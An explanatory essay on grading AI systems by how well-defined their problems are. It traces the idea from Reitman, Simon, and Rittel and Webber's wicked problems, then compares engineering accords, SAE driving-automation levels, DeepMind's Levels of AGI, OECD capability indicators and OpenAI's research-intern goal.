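# Grading AI systems by how well-defined their problems are

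## Well-defined and ill-defined problems

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do or how safe it is. Most capability evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A benchmark might contain a few hundred mathematics questions with known answers, or a collection of faulty programs with automatic tests that show whether a repair works. The result is usually a percentage, which gives little information about other kinds of work. In much of the work of a hospital or an engineering firm, tasks are only partly described, circumstances change along the way, and several people have a legitimate say in judging the result. Some evaluation schemes therefore grade a system by the kind of problem it can handle, from fully specified tasks at the bottom to vague ones at the top, much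 as engineering professions grade their members. No such scheme is an established standard. The ideas go back to psychologists, computer scientists and planners of the 1960s and 1970s, who asked what makes some problems well-defined and others not.

### The parts of a problem

A problem has four parts: the starting state, the moves the solver is allowed to make, the test of success, and the setting in which the work takes place, including events the solver doesn't cause. Definedness is how completely these parts are fixed before work begins. In a well-defined problem all four are fixed, so anyone can tell a solution from a failure, though checking may be slow. In an ill-defined problem at least one part is missing or in dispute, most often the test of success.

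Puzzles are the clearest examples of well-defined problems. Psychologists have for decades used one in which DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a sum, each letter stands for a digit, and the solver is told that D is 5 and must find the rest. Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, took this as his model of a well-defined problem. The letters and the clue are the starting state, the only moves are replacing a letter with a digit and adding, and adding the numbers shows whether an answer is right. Nothing outside the puzzle can change it while the solver is working. Goel contrasted it with designing a bridge or writing a novel, where the starting state is incomplete, the goal is even less complete, and the moves are not specified at all.

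Any one part can also be open while the others are fixed. A doctor may know the treatments and what recovery would look like, but not which of three diseases the patient has. A prize for the fastest crossing of a river "by any means" has a clear test but no list of moves. "Write eight good bars for piano" fixes the instrument and the length, but what counts as good is a matter of taste. A courier may have a complete list of addresses but work in an open setting, where events that the task description did not list can occur, such as roads closing without notice.

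Nye, Boyce and Sottilare, in *Defining the Ill-Defined*, worked out this independence for tutoring software. They split a task into states, actions, goals and assessments, and count any of these as ill-defined when experts do not converge on a countable number of agreed elements. Their two extremes are basic algebra and the stability of a country, where the parties may want opposite things: the United States and the Taliban had very different goals for a stable government in Afghanistan. They also list reasons why experts fail to agree:

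- Experts may value the same outcome differently.
- The task may depend on a context that nobody has stated. One programmer prefers brief code and another prefers thorough documentation, and both might agree once they heard what the code was for.
- Experts may carry different mental models, or use different names for the same thing.
- Everyone may agree on the aim while nobody can observe it directly, as with long-term economic growth.

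The difference between these causes matters when grading a solver, because asking a question can supply unstated context but cannot resolve a conflict of values.

Nye and colleagues add that a whole field is too large to classify, because nearly every field mixes well-defined and ill-defined tasks. Mitrovic and Weerasinghe likewise treat the field and the task as separate dimensions in *Revisiting Ill-Definedness and the Consequences for ITSs*. Definedness is therefore a property of particular tasks, and a grade for all of "medicine" or "law" would mean little.

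### Open constraints and ill-structured problems

Walter Reitman, a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave the subject its first extensive treatment. *Heuristic Decision Procedures, Open Constraints and the Structure of Ill-Defined Problems* (Reitman, 1964) sorted problems by which parts the problem statement supplies and which it omits. Reitman used "constraint" for any element of a problem's definition and "open constraint" for one that the statement leaves incomplete.

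In Reitman's best-known case, he and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud over several days while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up one theme under strict rules. *Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard* (Bell, 2021) reconstructs the study from the 1960 working paper. The task came with one major constraint, "that the end product be a fugue", which was very open, and the composer supplied the rest while working. For example, when looking for a melody to set against the theme, the composer tried an enlarged syncopation and dropped it at once because it repeated the theme. From then on, "do not repeat the theme" was a requirement, though nobody had set it. Reitman called this growth in constraints "constraint proliferation". On his account, the solver of an ill-defined problem writes much of the specification, so two composers given the same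 instruction may end up solving quite different problems.

Herbert Simon, who had helped to build some of the earliest problem-solving programs and worked at the same institution, continued the discussion nine years later. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, denied that anyone could define a well-structured problem formally (his "well structured" and "ill structured" correspond to well-defined and ill-defined). He offered six characteristics instead, which a problem may have to a greater or lesser extent:

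1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. Some representation, which Simon calls a problem space, can hold the starting state, the goal and every state the solver may reach or consider in between.
3. That representation also covers the moves, both the legal ones and those the solver might merely think about.
4. It can hold any knowledge the solver may acquire about the problem.
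5. If the task involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts with complete accuracy how the world will respond.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The requirement that computation be practicable makes the classification depend on the solver. Simon illustrated its consequences with chess, which he described as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. Every chess position has a best move in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score that may be wrong about what will happen on the real board. Choosing a single move by such a score is a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is ill structured because each move is irrevocable, the opponent may reply in a way the program did not foresee, and the player has to keep redefining the problem.

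An architect's work follows the same pattern. A client asks for a house and gives a number of rooms and a budget. There is no definite test of a good house, and no list of possible materials could be complete (Simon's includes wood, camel hides and ice). But the architect never has to work on the whole problem at once. Thinking about a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind support, roofing and utilities, and utilities bring to mind heating. Memory or a handbook then supplies a requirement, such as 70 degrees indoors when it is 5 below zero outside, and for a while the task is an ordinary engineering calculation. Simon describes problem solving in general as alternating between two processes. One works on whatever small, well-structured problem is at hand. The other notices familiar features, retrieves new constraints and alternatives from a large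 memory, and changes the problem accordingly.

Simon acknowledges that this method has drawbacks: solutions to separate parts of a problem can interfere with one another, the finished design may break a requirement that an earlier draft met, and the designer may never think of an important requirement. Organisations guard against this by consulting specialists and then bargaining. Simon quotes a description of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which about fourteen departments each added their demands and conflicts were settled at round-table conferences before the governing Board approved the design.

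Two of Simon's conclusions bear on a scheme of tiers. First, whether a problem is well structured depends on the solver. Designing a house is an ill-structured problem only for an architect who does not use a standard design, so the same request can be open for one solver and routine for another. Second, problems become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver. Simon grants that much problem-solving effort goes into this preparation and only a fraction into solving the prepared problem. On a benchmark, the task writer has usually done the preparation, so a high score is evidence about the remaining fraction. This is perhaps the best argument for grading AI systems by how well-defined their problems are.

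Simon saw no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of mechanism for ill-structured problems, only larger memories and better ways to use them.

### Wicked problems

In the same year, two Berkeley professors, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber, reached a much more pessimistic view from American social policy. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls the problems of mathematics, chess and chemistry "tame", because the goal is clear and so is whether it has been reached. It calls planning problems "wicked", in the sense of tricky or malignant, and lists ten properties of them, most of which concern one of the four parts of a problem.

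A wicked problem has no well-defined starting state, because it has no definitive formulation. It can always be seen as a symptom of another problem, and the explanation people choose for it determines the remedy. "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" uses poverty as an example. If poverty means low income, the cause may lie in the economy or in the skills of the workforce. If the cause is a lack of skills, schools become part of the problem, and if it is poor health, so do clinics. The paper states that "the formulation of a wicked problem is the problem", so nobody can first understand it and then solve it.

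The set of allowed moves is also undefined, because no list exists of what a city may do about street crime. Rittel and Webber's suggestions include disarming the police and repealing the laws that make certain acts crimes. Repealing those laws would lower the crime rate by changing what counts as a crime.

Three properties concern the test of success. There is no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Answers can be better or worse but not true or false, and people judge them differently depending on their interests and ideology. The consequences continue for years, so no test is immediate or final. Suppose a city hires more police, and arrests then rise while offences also rise, slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Supporters can point to the arrests or argue that crime would otherwise have risen faster, but no experiment can settle whether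 the policy worked.

The remaining properties come from the setting. Every attempt counts, since nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then undo it. Each case may differ from earlier ones in a way that outweighs all the similarities. And planners are held responsible for the harm they cause, whereas scientists can propose a hypothesis that turns out to be false without being penalized.

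### Where the two accounts part

Simon's account and Rittel and Webber's overlap more than their tone suggests. Both reject the textbook sequence of defining a problem and then solving it, and both describe a problem that changes as the work proceeds. But Simon sees converting a vague problem into precise ones as the way competent people work, while Rittel and Webber hold that the whole difficulty lies in this conversion. They point out that an optimisation model needs a space of solutions, a set of constraints and a measure of performance. They argue that producing these is the wicked part, and probably more essential than searching for the best solution afterwards. They also call it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem prematurely.

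Much of the disagreement is about who may decide what counts as success. Simon's architect has a client, and his battleship has a Board whose approval is final. In the cases that interest Rittel and Webber, many parties are entitled to judge, but none has the power to set the test. If they are right, the obstacle at the vague end of the scale is sometimes a lack of authority rather than skill, and a more capable solver would be no closer to having that authority.

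Policy scholars still disagree about whether better methods can resolve wicked problems. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, presents systematic procedures for structuring and solving them. *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* traces such problems to the institutions in which planners work, and concludes that better administrative methods will not resolve them.

To bring evidence to the question, Goel compared think-aloud transcripts from expert designers, working on tasks such as an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, with transcripts from undergraduates working on the DONALD puzzle. Overt deduction produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle transcripts and 1.3% in the design transcripts. The architect split the post office into 34 components and attended to about 7% of the possible links between them, while one puzzle solver worked with six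 columns and attended to 20% of the possible links. Unlike the puzzle solvers, the designers also tried to change the client's expectations so that the problem would fit a solution they already knew how to produce. Goel explains this difference by the nature of the constraints. A player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but an architect who persuades a client to renovate instead of building a new house is still doing architecture.

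These figures come from five transcripts, and the two groups differed in expertise as well as in task. They make it likely that people work differently at the two ends of the scale, but they do not locate a boundary in between. Simon claimed that the two ends shade into each other and do not need different mechanisms. More than forty years later, Reed largely agreed in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, arguing that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems but apply differently as problems become more ill structured. On present evidence, a scale of definedness is best understood as a continuum, with the lines between its tiers set by convention.

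### Difficulty, length, verifiability and autonomy

Four other qualities of a task tend to rise or fall with definedness, and it is easy to mistake any of them for it.

Difficulty is the property most easily confused with being ill-defined. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one sentence, the rules of inference determine what counts as a step, and a proof is either valid or not. It was as well-defined as a problem can be, yet it took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. AI systems now prove long-standing conjectures of this kind. Several published definitions mix difficulty with definedness. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a teaching guide, reserves "well-structured" for problems that yield a right answer to a suitable algorithm, which makes a known method part of the definition. *Concepts, structures, and goals* counts a problem as ill-defined when its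 concepts, relations or criteria are underspecified, open to interpretation, or intractable, and intractability is a form of difficulty. Simon's requirement that the computation be practicable has a similar effect. He argued that a hard theorem may be ill structured for a given solver, because the proof may need ideas from outside the space in which the solver began. This is a sound observation about solvers, but it is awkward for grading them, because a task that changed tier with each candidate could not rank the candidates. Graders can avoid this problem by judging definedness by what the task statement fixes, which is the same for every candidate, and measuring difficulty separately.

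A problem's length is how long the work takes. Goel notes that his kind of puzzle takes minutes to hours and design problems take days to months, so in practice longer problems tend to be less well-defined. But a long problem can also be well-defined. For example, copying fifty thousand paper records into a database with a prescribed format would take a clerk months, even though every step is clear.

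Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check a finished result. It differs from definedness. The rules of chess completely determine the best move in a position, but checking a proposed move would mean following every continuation to the end of the game. Existing scales sometimes mix the two qualities. *Considering Ill-Definedness Of Problems From The Aspect Of Solution Space* (Le, Menzel and Pinkwart, 2010) sorts programming exercises into five classes of ill-definedness, using the variety of possible solutions for the lower four and verifiability for the top one. The lower four range from filling in one missing operator to developing a calculator for investment returns. In the top class, which includes "develop an investment simulation system", nobody can verify that a solution is correct, and its success depends on whether various groups of users find it acceptable.

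Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person's approval. A thermostat's task is entirely defined, yet it can hold a room at 20 degrees for years without anyone approving each switch of the boiler. In *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, Doshi and Moore (2025) describe work shared by people and AI systems along eight separate dimensions, including how well-defined a task is, how much checking its process and output require, and who has the authority to decide. They also observe that a well-defined output may be easier to check, which is why evaluators so often find these qualities together.

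### Four tasks in a clinic

The four tasks below, all from one imaginary clinic, illustrate how a scale from well-defined to ill-defined problems might look, but they are not a standard. A tier is one step on such a scale.

| Tier | Task | Starting state | Allowed moves | Test of success | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assign 40 patients to 40 slots under listed constraints | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Closed |
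| 2 | Keep that schedule working for a week of cancellations and absences | Fixed on Monday, then changing | Fixed | Fixed | Open |
| 3 | "Cut missed appointments", with no statement of acceptable cost | Mostly fixed, from the clinic's records | Partly open | Open | Open |
| 4 | "Patients are unhappy with us; decide what to do" | Open | Open | Open | Open |

In tier 1, a receptionist could write down the constraints: one patient needs the interpreter who comes on Tuesdays, another cannot arrive before ten, and two clinicians share a room. There are about 8 × 10^47 ways to put 40 people into 40 slots, so finding a schedule that satisfies everyone may be hard, but a short program can check any proposed schedule immediately.

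Tier 2, the week of cancellations and absences, keeps the same constraints and test but has an open setting, because nobody has listed which patients will cancel or which nurse will fall ill. Like Simon's chess player, the scheduler faces a series of small, clear problems and one large, shifting one. Moving a patient into Monday's empty slot can look right at the time, but on Wednesday it may turn out that someone with stricter needs could have used the slot. By then the first patient has already been seen, so the move can't be undone.

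Missed appointments are easy to count, but the instruction "Cut missed appointments" doesn't specify how much staff time, extra waiting and lost access the clinic will accept in exchange. Reminder calls would lower the number, but so would taking deposits, turning away anyone who has missed two visits, or booking no one at all. This may be only what Nye and colleagues call under-specification, in which case one question to the manager would supply most of what is missing. But the manager, the doctors and the patients may answer that question differently.

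In tier 4, the clinic's patients are unhappy, and the solver has to find out what the problem is. The patients may be complaining about waiting times, a brusque receptionist, the cost of treatment or the treatment itself, and each points to a different remedy, as with poverty. The answer also depends on whom the solver asks. Rittel and Webber remark that people in an organisation tend to see problems on a level below their own, so a police chief asks for better hardware. The four parts of a problem also leave out what is bad about the present situation, which is the only thing the clinic has supplied. *The Problem with Problems* objects that, because of this omission, a starting state plus a goal describes a puzzle and not a problem.

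The four tasks open the parts of a problem in a particular order, the setting first and then the test of success, but the theory does not require that order. Even if each part could only be fixed or open, there would be sixteen combinations, and a four-step ladder covers only four. Reitman's fugue fits none of the clinic's four steps, because its setting is closed, with nothing interrupting the composer from outside, while its test of success is largely the composer's own.

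## Existing level scales for people and machines

Engineering has long sorted its members in a way similar to the clinic's four illustrative tiers. Engineering bodies in many countries distinguish engineers, technologists and technicians by whether they can handle complex, broadly-defined or well-defined problems. The best-known scales for machines have numbered steps, but most of them grade things like how much of a task a machine does without help, or how it compares with people, rather than how well-defined its problems are.

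### Engineers, technologists and technicians

The International Engineering Alliance is an umbrella organisation for agreements under which national engineering bodies recognise one another's qualifications. Three of the agreements cover educational programmes: the Washington Accord for engineers (usually four to five years), the Sydney Accord for engineering technologists (three to four years) and the Dublin Accord for engineering technicians (two to three years). Roughly, an engineer reasons from first principles, a technologist applies established methods of analysis, and a technician follows codified procedures.

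Each group has its own kind of problem, and the International Engineering Alliance (2021) distinguishes the three kinds by seven features. In shortened form they are:

| Feature | Complex (engineer) | Broadly-defined (technologist) | Well-defined (technician) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge required | In-depth engineering knowledge that allows work from first principles | Engineering knowledge, with emphasis on applying developed technology | Extensive practical knowledge, supported by theory |
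| Conflicting requirements | Wide-ranging or conflicting technical and non-technical issues | A variety of conflicting issues | Several issues, with no mention of conflict |
| Analysis | No obvious solution; finding a suitable model takes abstract thinking and originality | Well-proven techniques and models are enough | Standardised methods are enough |
| Familiarity | Rare or novel | One of a familiar family of problems | Frequent, and known to most practitioners |
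| Codes of practice | Do not cover the problem | May cover only part of it | Cover it |
| Stakeholders | Diverse groups with widely varying needs, or several disciplines | Several groups whose needs occasionally conflict | A limited range of people with differing needs |
| Interdependence | Many components or sub-problems | Components of systems within a complex problem | Discrete components |

The non-technical issues include ethics, law, politics and sustainability.

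A problem counts as complex if it meets the first requirement, which concerns knowledge, and has "some or all" of the other six features. The same rule applies in the other two columns. Two assessors could disagree about how many features count as "some". According to McGill University's *Graduate Attributes and Indicators*, Canada's accreditation board adopted the international definition in 2012 and requires in-depth knowledge and at least one other feature.

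This rule admits some well-defined problems. Suppose someone gives an engineer the exact shape, materials and loads of a jet engine and asks how it will vibrate, to within a stated error. The starting state, the physics and the test of success are all fixed, as in a puzzle, but the problem is arguably complex because the calculation takes in-depth knowledge and the engine has many interacting parts. The rule also excludes some ill-defined problems. The clinic whose patients are unhappy has a problem with every part open, but solving it takes no engineering knowledge, so it isn't a complex engineering problem and doesn't fit the other two columns either.

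Four of the seven features affect how well defined a problem is. Conflicting requirements and diverse stakeholders make the test of success harder to settle. The kind of analysis needed and the reach of the codes affect which moves are allowed. Codes also affect the test, since a building code may prescribe the load a floor must carry. The other three describe something else. Knowledge and familiarity concern the solver or the profession as much as the problem. Simon made a similar point when he observed that a house is routine for an architect with a standard design. Interdependence is closer to the size of the problem.

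The engineering scale also starts at a higher level than the clinical one. A technician's problem is "well-defined" by the standards of engineering practice, but it can still involve legal and ethical issues and people who want different things, none of which occur in the DONALD puzzle.

*Recognising, defining and solving complex problems*, guidance from the professional body Engineering New Zealand, uses a simpler contrast based on predictability. Its example of a "determinate" problem is rebuilding an engine. A beginner can learn the process from a video, and the engine will start and run if the mechanic has followed it. Replacing equipment may be physically difficult but is unlikely to be complex, because the system is well known and the problem has clear boundaries. The guidance separates how difficult a problem is from how well-defined it is more cleanly than the seven features do, at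 least where the difficulty is physical.

The verbs that describe what graduates do show most clearly how well-defined their problems are. Each of the Alliance's eleven attributes has a common core and a different ending for each group. In problem analysis, engineers and technologists "identify, formulate, research literature and analyze" problems, while technicians only "identify and analyze" them. In design, engineers and technologists work to meet "identified needs", while technicians help to meet "specified needs". A technician therefore receives a problem after someone else has done what Simon called the preparation.

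### How engineering programmes are assessed

National accreditation bodies evaluate degree programmes against standards they each set, and the International Engineering Alliance doesn't examine graduates. The Alliance's *Graduate Attributes and Professional Competences* (2021), which contains the definitions above, is a common reference point but expressly not an "international standard". Programmes in two countries need only be substantially equivalent, which means that graduates of either could start work and train towards registration as a professional. To judge equivalence, members of the accords consider the attributes together with indicators of a good programme, such as its design, resources and teaching, and how it confirms that students have acquired the attributes.

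Membership is voluntary. The International Engineering Alliance's *Accord Rules and Procedures* (2023) explains that members recognise one another's accreditation systems. The claim that a particular graduate can handle complex problems therefore depends on a chain of trust. A university judges the student's work, a national body judges the university, and the other members accept the national body's judgement. Students in different countries do not sit a common examination of complex problems.

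The document also leaves open what would count as evidence. It prescribes no performance indicators, though it gives an example of what a jurisdiction might look for in a designer:

1. analysing a requirement and writing a detailed specification
2. producing a range of possible solutions
3. evaluating them against the requirements and for their wider impacts
4. developing the chosen one fully
5. producing the documents needed to build it

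Most benchmarks for AI systems start after the first of these.

A degree in this system is evidence only of potential. Before they register, graduates spend a period working with practitioners and taking on more responsibility. The assessment for registration is meant to be holistic, because taking responsibility in a real situation involves more than a set of separately demonstrated attributes. It also considers the setting, which the seven characteristics hardly cover. For this purpose, the Alliance classifies engineering activities as well as problems. Complex activities have significant consequences that are hard to predict or mitigate, broadly-defined activities have reasonably predictable consequences, and well-defined activities have predictable, mostly local ones.

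### Driving automation

The most widely used level scale for machines comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. Its standard J3016, in the 2021 edition, defines six levels of driving automation according to how a human driver and a system divide the work of driving:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over when something goes wrong | Setting |
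|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

The scale grades autonomy, since each step up to level 4 moves a duty from the driver to the system. Only the last column relates to how well-defined the problem is. J3016 uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a manufacturer has designed a feature to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and geographical areas. The manufacturer chooses these limits at levels 1 to 4. Level 5 has none, although vehicles are still not required to cope with a flooded road or a white-out that would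 stop a competent human.

Below level 5, a driving-automation level does not measure how open the setting is. A shuttle that follows one loop of a private campus at walking pace, in dry weather and with nobody at the wheel, can be level 4. A driver-assistance feature that works on motorways across a continent is level 2 if the driver has to keep watching the road, even though its setting is far more varied than the shuttle's. The settings of two level 4 taxi services can also differ greatly if only one of them operates in snow.

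J3016 keeps the other three parts of the problem nearly constant. Its driving task excludes choosing a destination and deciding whether to travel, so the standard never considers the purpose of the journey, which could be ill-defined. The controls are the same at every level. The standard also assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intent rather than by test scores, so a level is a declaration of who is supposed to do what. For grading systems by how well-defined their problems are, the operational design domain is probably more useful than the levels, because it states the limits of the setting separately from the level.

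### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for progress towards it in *Levels of AGI* (2024). The scale grades performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "no AI", each defined by comparison with people:

- "Emerging" systems equal or slightly exceed an unskilled person.
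- "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- "Expert" systems reach the 90th percentile.
- "Virtuoso" systems reach the 99th.
- "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

Generality has two values, narrow and general. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo was a narrow virtuoso, and ChatGPT counted as an emerging general system when the scale first appeared in 2023.

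A system's level does not depend on how well-defined its tasks are. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so AlphaGo's high rank is not evidence that it could handle vaguer work. A general system has to do well on a wide range of tasks, presumably including some ill-defined ones. Morris and colleagues also say that generality requires knowing when to ask for clarification, which a system needs when a task description leaves something out. But a system could become more general by mastering another hundred well-defined tasks.

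Percentiles raise a further problem at the vague end. To place a system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, an evaluator needs a way of ranking the adults. This is easy for chess players, harder for architects, and may be impossible for people proposing policies on poverty, where judges with different interests would produce different rankings. Morris and colleagues ask for realistic tasks that people value, even if performance on them is hard to quantify, but they don't supply the tests. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* makes a related complaint about their top level, arguing that such definitions are abstract and difficult to measure in practice. (The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.)

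*Levels of AGI* handles autonomy better than most scales because it grades autonomy separately from capability. Its autonomy levels run from tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher autonomy possible, but people may still choose to use a very capable system as a tool. It would make sense to grade definedness separately from autonomy too, because a system that can handle a vague problem need not be allowed to act on its solution.

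### The OECD problem-solving scale

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, with nine scales for areas such as language, vision and problem solving. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them, and 25 researchers reviewed them. Each scale has five levels, from tasks that AI solved long ago to performance that reproduces every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The experts estimate AI performance where no good test exists, which is common at the upper levels.

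Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. The OECD words its five levels roughly as follows:

1. The system works in structured domains and with precise technical terms, such as logical constraints or equations. It can plan, schedule, and diagnose straightforward illnesses from structured data. These are problems "where the problem is specified", like the questions in typical standardised tests for people.
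2. The system combines calculation with qualitative reasoning, for instance about space or time, and can predict how a situation may change. The problem is "described using conventional domain abstractions", meaning the concepts that specialists normally use.
3. The system handles "problems described in everyday language" by translating them into structured models, as a student does with a word problem. It can also infer what people intend, and it can solve social and ethical problems that are "directly described".
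4. The system solves everyday common-sense problems and some professional ones in fields like medicine, law and journalism. It builds rapport with users and learns from experience. In a complex social environment it can "identify problems that need to be solved" and work out an approach.
5. The system can "identify and solve unstructured, real-world problems that involve social complexity", draw on several domains, and deal with problems that interact with other problems. It forms long-term relationships, understands emotions and resolves conflicts. The OECD calls this level aspirational.

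Of all the AI scales, this one comes closest to ranking problems by how well-defined they are. At levels 1 and 2, somebody has already expressed the problem in technical terms. At level 3, the system does this itself from someone else's description. At level 4, the system gets no description and has to notice the problem itself. Level 5 adds problems entangled with other problems, which Rittel and Webber consider a mark of wicked problems. Forbus and Kyllonen name four things that make problem solving hard for AI: the type of solution, the range of alternatives, the complexity of the expert knowledge, and the complexity of formulating and interpreting a model. They think that most of the remaining challenges lie in the last two, and that the hardest involve spotting problems in everyday situations and giving them enough structure to work on.

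However, a higher level doesn't always mean a less well-defined problem. The step from level 2 to level 3 depends largely on the language of the description, and everyday language can describe a well-defined problem. The clinic's task of scheduling 40 patients into 40 slots is at level 1 if the receptionist writes the constraints as formulas, but at level 3 if she dictates them in ordinary sentences, even though the problem is equally well-defined.

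The scale also does not account for disagreement about whether a problem has been solved. An ethical dilemma that someone has directly described belongs to level 3, even though reasonable people may never agree on the answer, while finding an unreported fault in a hospital's rota would belong to level 4, even if everyone accepted the correction immediately. The rota problem ranks higher because nobody had pointed it out, which is a sensible way to rank the work of formulating a problem.

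Levels 4 and 5 also require human-like social abilities. Suppose a system could take a vague request for a bridge, study the site and the traffic, settle the open requirements and produce a good design, but had no talent for rapport or emotional understanding. It would be strong at ill-defined problems, but it's unclear whether it would reach level 4. The indicators include social abilities because they are meant to compare AI with human abilities for education and employment policy, but this makes them a poor measure of definedness alone.

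### The current OECD rating and its date

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the state-of-the-art AI systems of November 2024 at level 2 for problem solving.

Symbolic systems, a part of AI that most people never see, apply explicit rules and logic. They had long exceeded people in narrow areas such as planning logistics or checking that a circuit design meets its specification. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could read problems stated in ordinary language, a level 3 ability. But the experts considered them brittle and prone to making things up, and put them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle. They took the same view of the preview of OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

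The OECD gives two versions of its rule for awarding a level. In the overview, a system must "consistently and reliably" have most aspects of the ability described at that level. In the methods chapter, a rating means that AI can reproduce all aspects up to that level, although a specific system may lack some. The choice between "most" and "all" could decide the level of a system that reads everyday language well but reasons unreliably.

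The OECD's published rating is still level 2. It is two years old, and there is no sign of an update, although the OECD planned a first one for the beginning of 2026. *From PISA to AI*, an article introducing the indicators, promised a first comprehensive version once the OECD had gathered feedback and developed a systematic procedure for updates. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew comments in February 2026, still describes the indicators as a beta version and lists keeping them up to date as one of two priorities for the year. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists publications up to 26 May 2026, and none is a new edition.

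The overview refers readers to the full version of the indicators for an assessment of two stronger reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, but the problem-solving section there doesn't discuss either of them. The rating therefore predates most of the progress in reasoning models and in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools. It is best read as a historical record, and its judgement that language models belong near level 1 is out of date. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper that builds on the scales, compares AI capabilities with the requirements of occupations and finds the largest gaps in jobs that need contextual judgement, complex decisions and responsibility. Any such comparison that used the 2024 ratings would exaggerate the gap.

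According to the International Engineering Alliance's *Graduate Attributes & Professional Competencies*, engineering bodies choose attributes that should stay valid for long periods and change them only after considerable debate, and the working group behind the 2021 revision began about three years earlier. That pace works because human graduates change slowly. A scale for AI can also keep its level descriptions for years, but each rating needs a date and a named system because it may be out of date within months.

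### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced two goals for its own research: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI didn't present these goals as a scale, but they form one with two levels, and its definition of the lower level refers directly to how well-defined the problems are. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal according to its own measurements.

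OpenAI defines a research intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The definition combines how well-defined the task is, how autonomous the system is, and how long the task takes, all of which can vary independently. One system might manage a vague task that takes an hour but fail at a precise one that takes a week, while another does the reverse, and it is unclear from the definition which is closer to being an intern. The definition also gives no success rate, and OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a research task well-defined.

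The researcher has a looser description. It should be able to work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Both goals keep people in charge, but the change from "direction" to "supervision" may mean that a person gives the intern its tasks and only oversees the researcher, which would then have to find worthwhile questions itself. On that reading, the two goals differ mainly in how well-defined their problems are. However, Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, describes the researcher as an "even better" system, which suggests more of the ability the intern already has. An evaluator testing whether the system can find its own questions would give it a research area and see what it chooses to study, while one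 testing for more of the intern's ability would give it longer and harder assignments.

OpenAI's account of its own laboratory fits the idea of an intern. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company sorted the output of its coding agents using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing and communicating. Use of the agents grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their output. People still largely decide what to work on, which is the least defined of the six phases.

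This shows what researchers chose to delegate, which is only indirect evidence of what agents can do. Researchers may keep the planning because agents do it badly, because they enjoy it, or because the company wants people to make those decisions. OpenAI also reports that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks, so researchers often don't hand over even the well-defined tasks completely.

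### Which parts of definedness the scales vary

OpenAI's intern would be hard to place on the engineering scale. It resembles an engineer in the knowledge it needs, since AI research tasks can draw on the field's most recent work, but it resembles a technician in working on problems that someone else has already specified. Among people, advanced knowledge and the ability to handle poorly defined problems tend to go together because longer degree programmes teach both, so the accords can treat them as a single step without much harm. AI systems don't acquire them through the same training, so anyone copying the engineering categories for AI would have to choose which of the two the tiers measure.

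The test of success gets the least attention in the AI scales. J3016 holds it constant, *Levels of AGI* needs a settled test to compute percentiles, and the OECD scale places disputed ethical questions below problems whose answers may be uncontroversial. Only the engineering definitions explicitly treat conflict among the people affected as a reason to put a problem in a higher class.

In the table below, "yes" means that a higher level or class goes with a more open version of that part.

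| Scale | Starting state | Allowed moves | Test of success | Setting | What else it grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering accords | Partly: technicians do not formulate the problem | Yes: from standard methods to original ones | Yes: from differing needs to widely varying ones | Only in the separate classes of activity | Knowledge, familiarity, number of parts and responsibility |
| SAE J3016 | No | No | No | Only at level 5; below that, the manufacturer declares limits | Autonomy, which determines levels 0 to 4 |
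| Levels of AGI | No | No | No | No | Performance relative to people, and generality; autonomy has its own scale |
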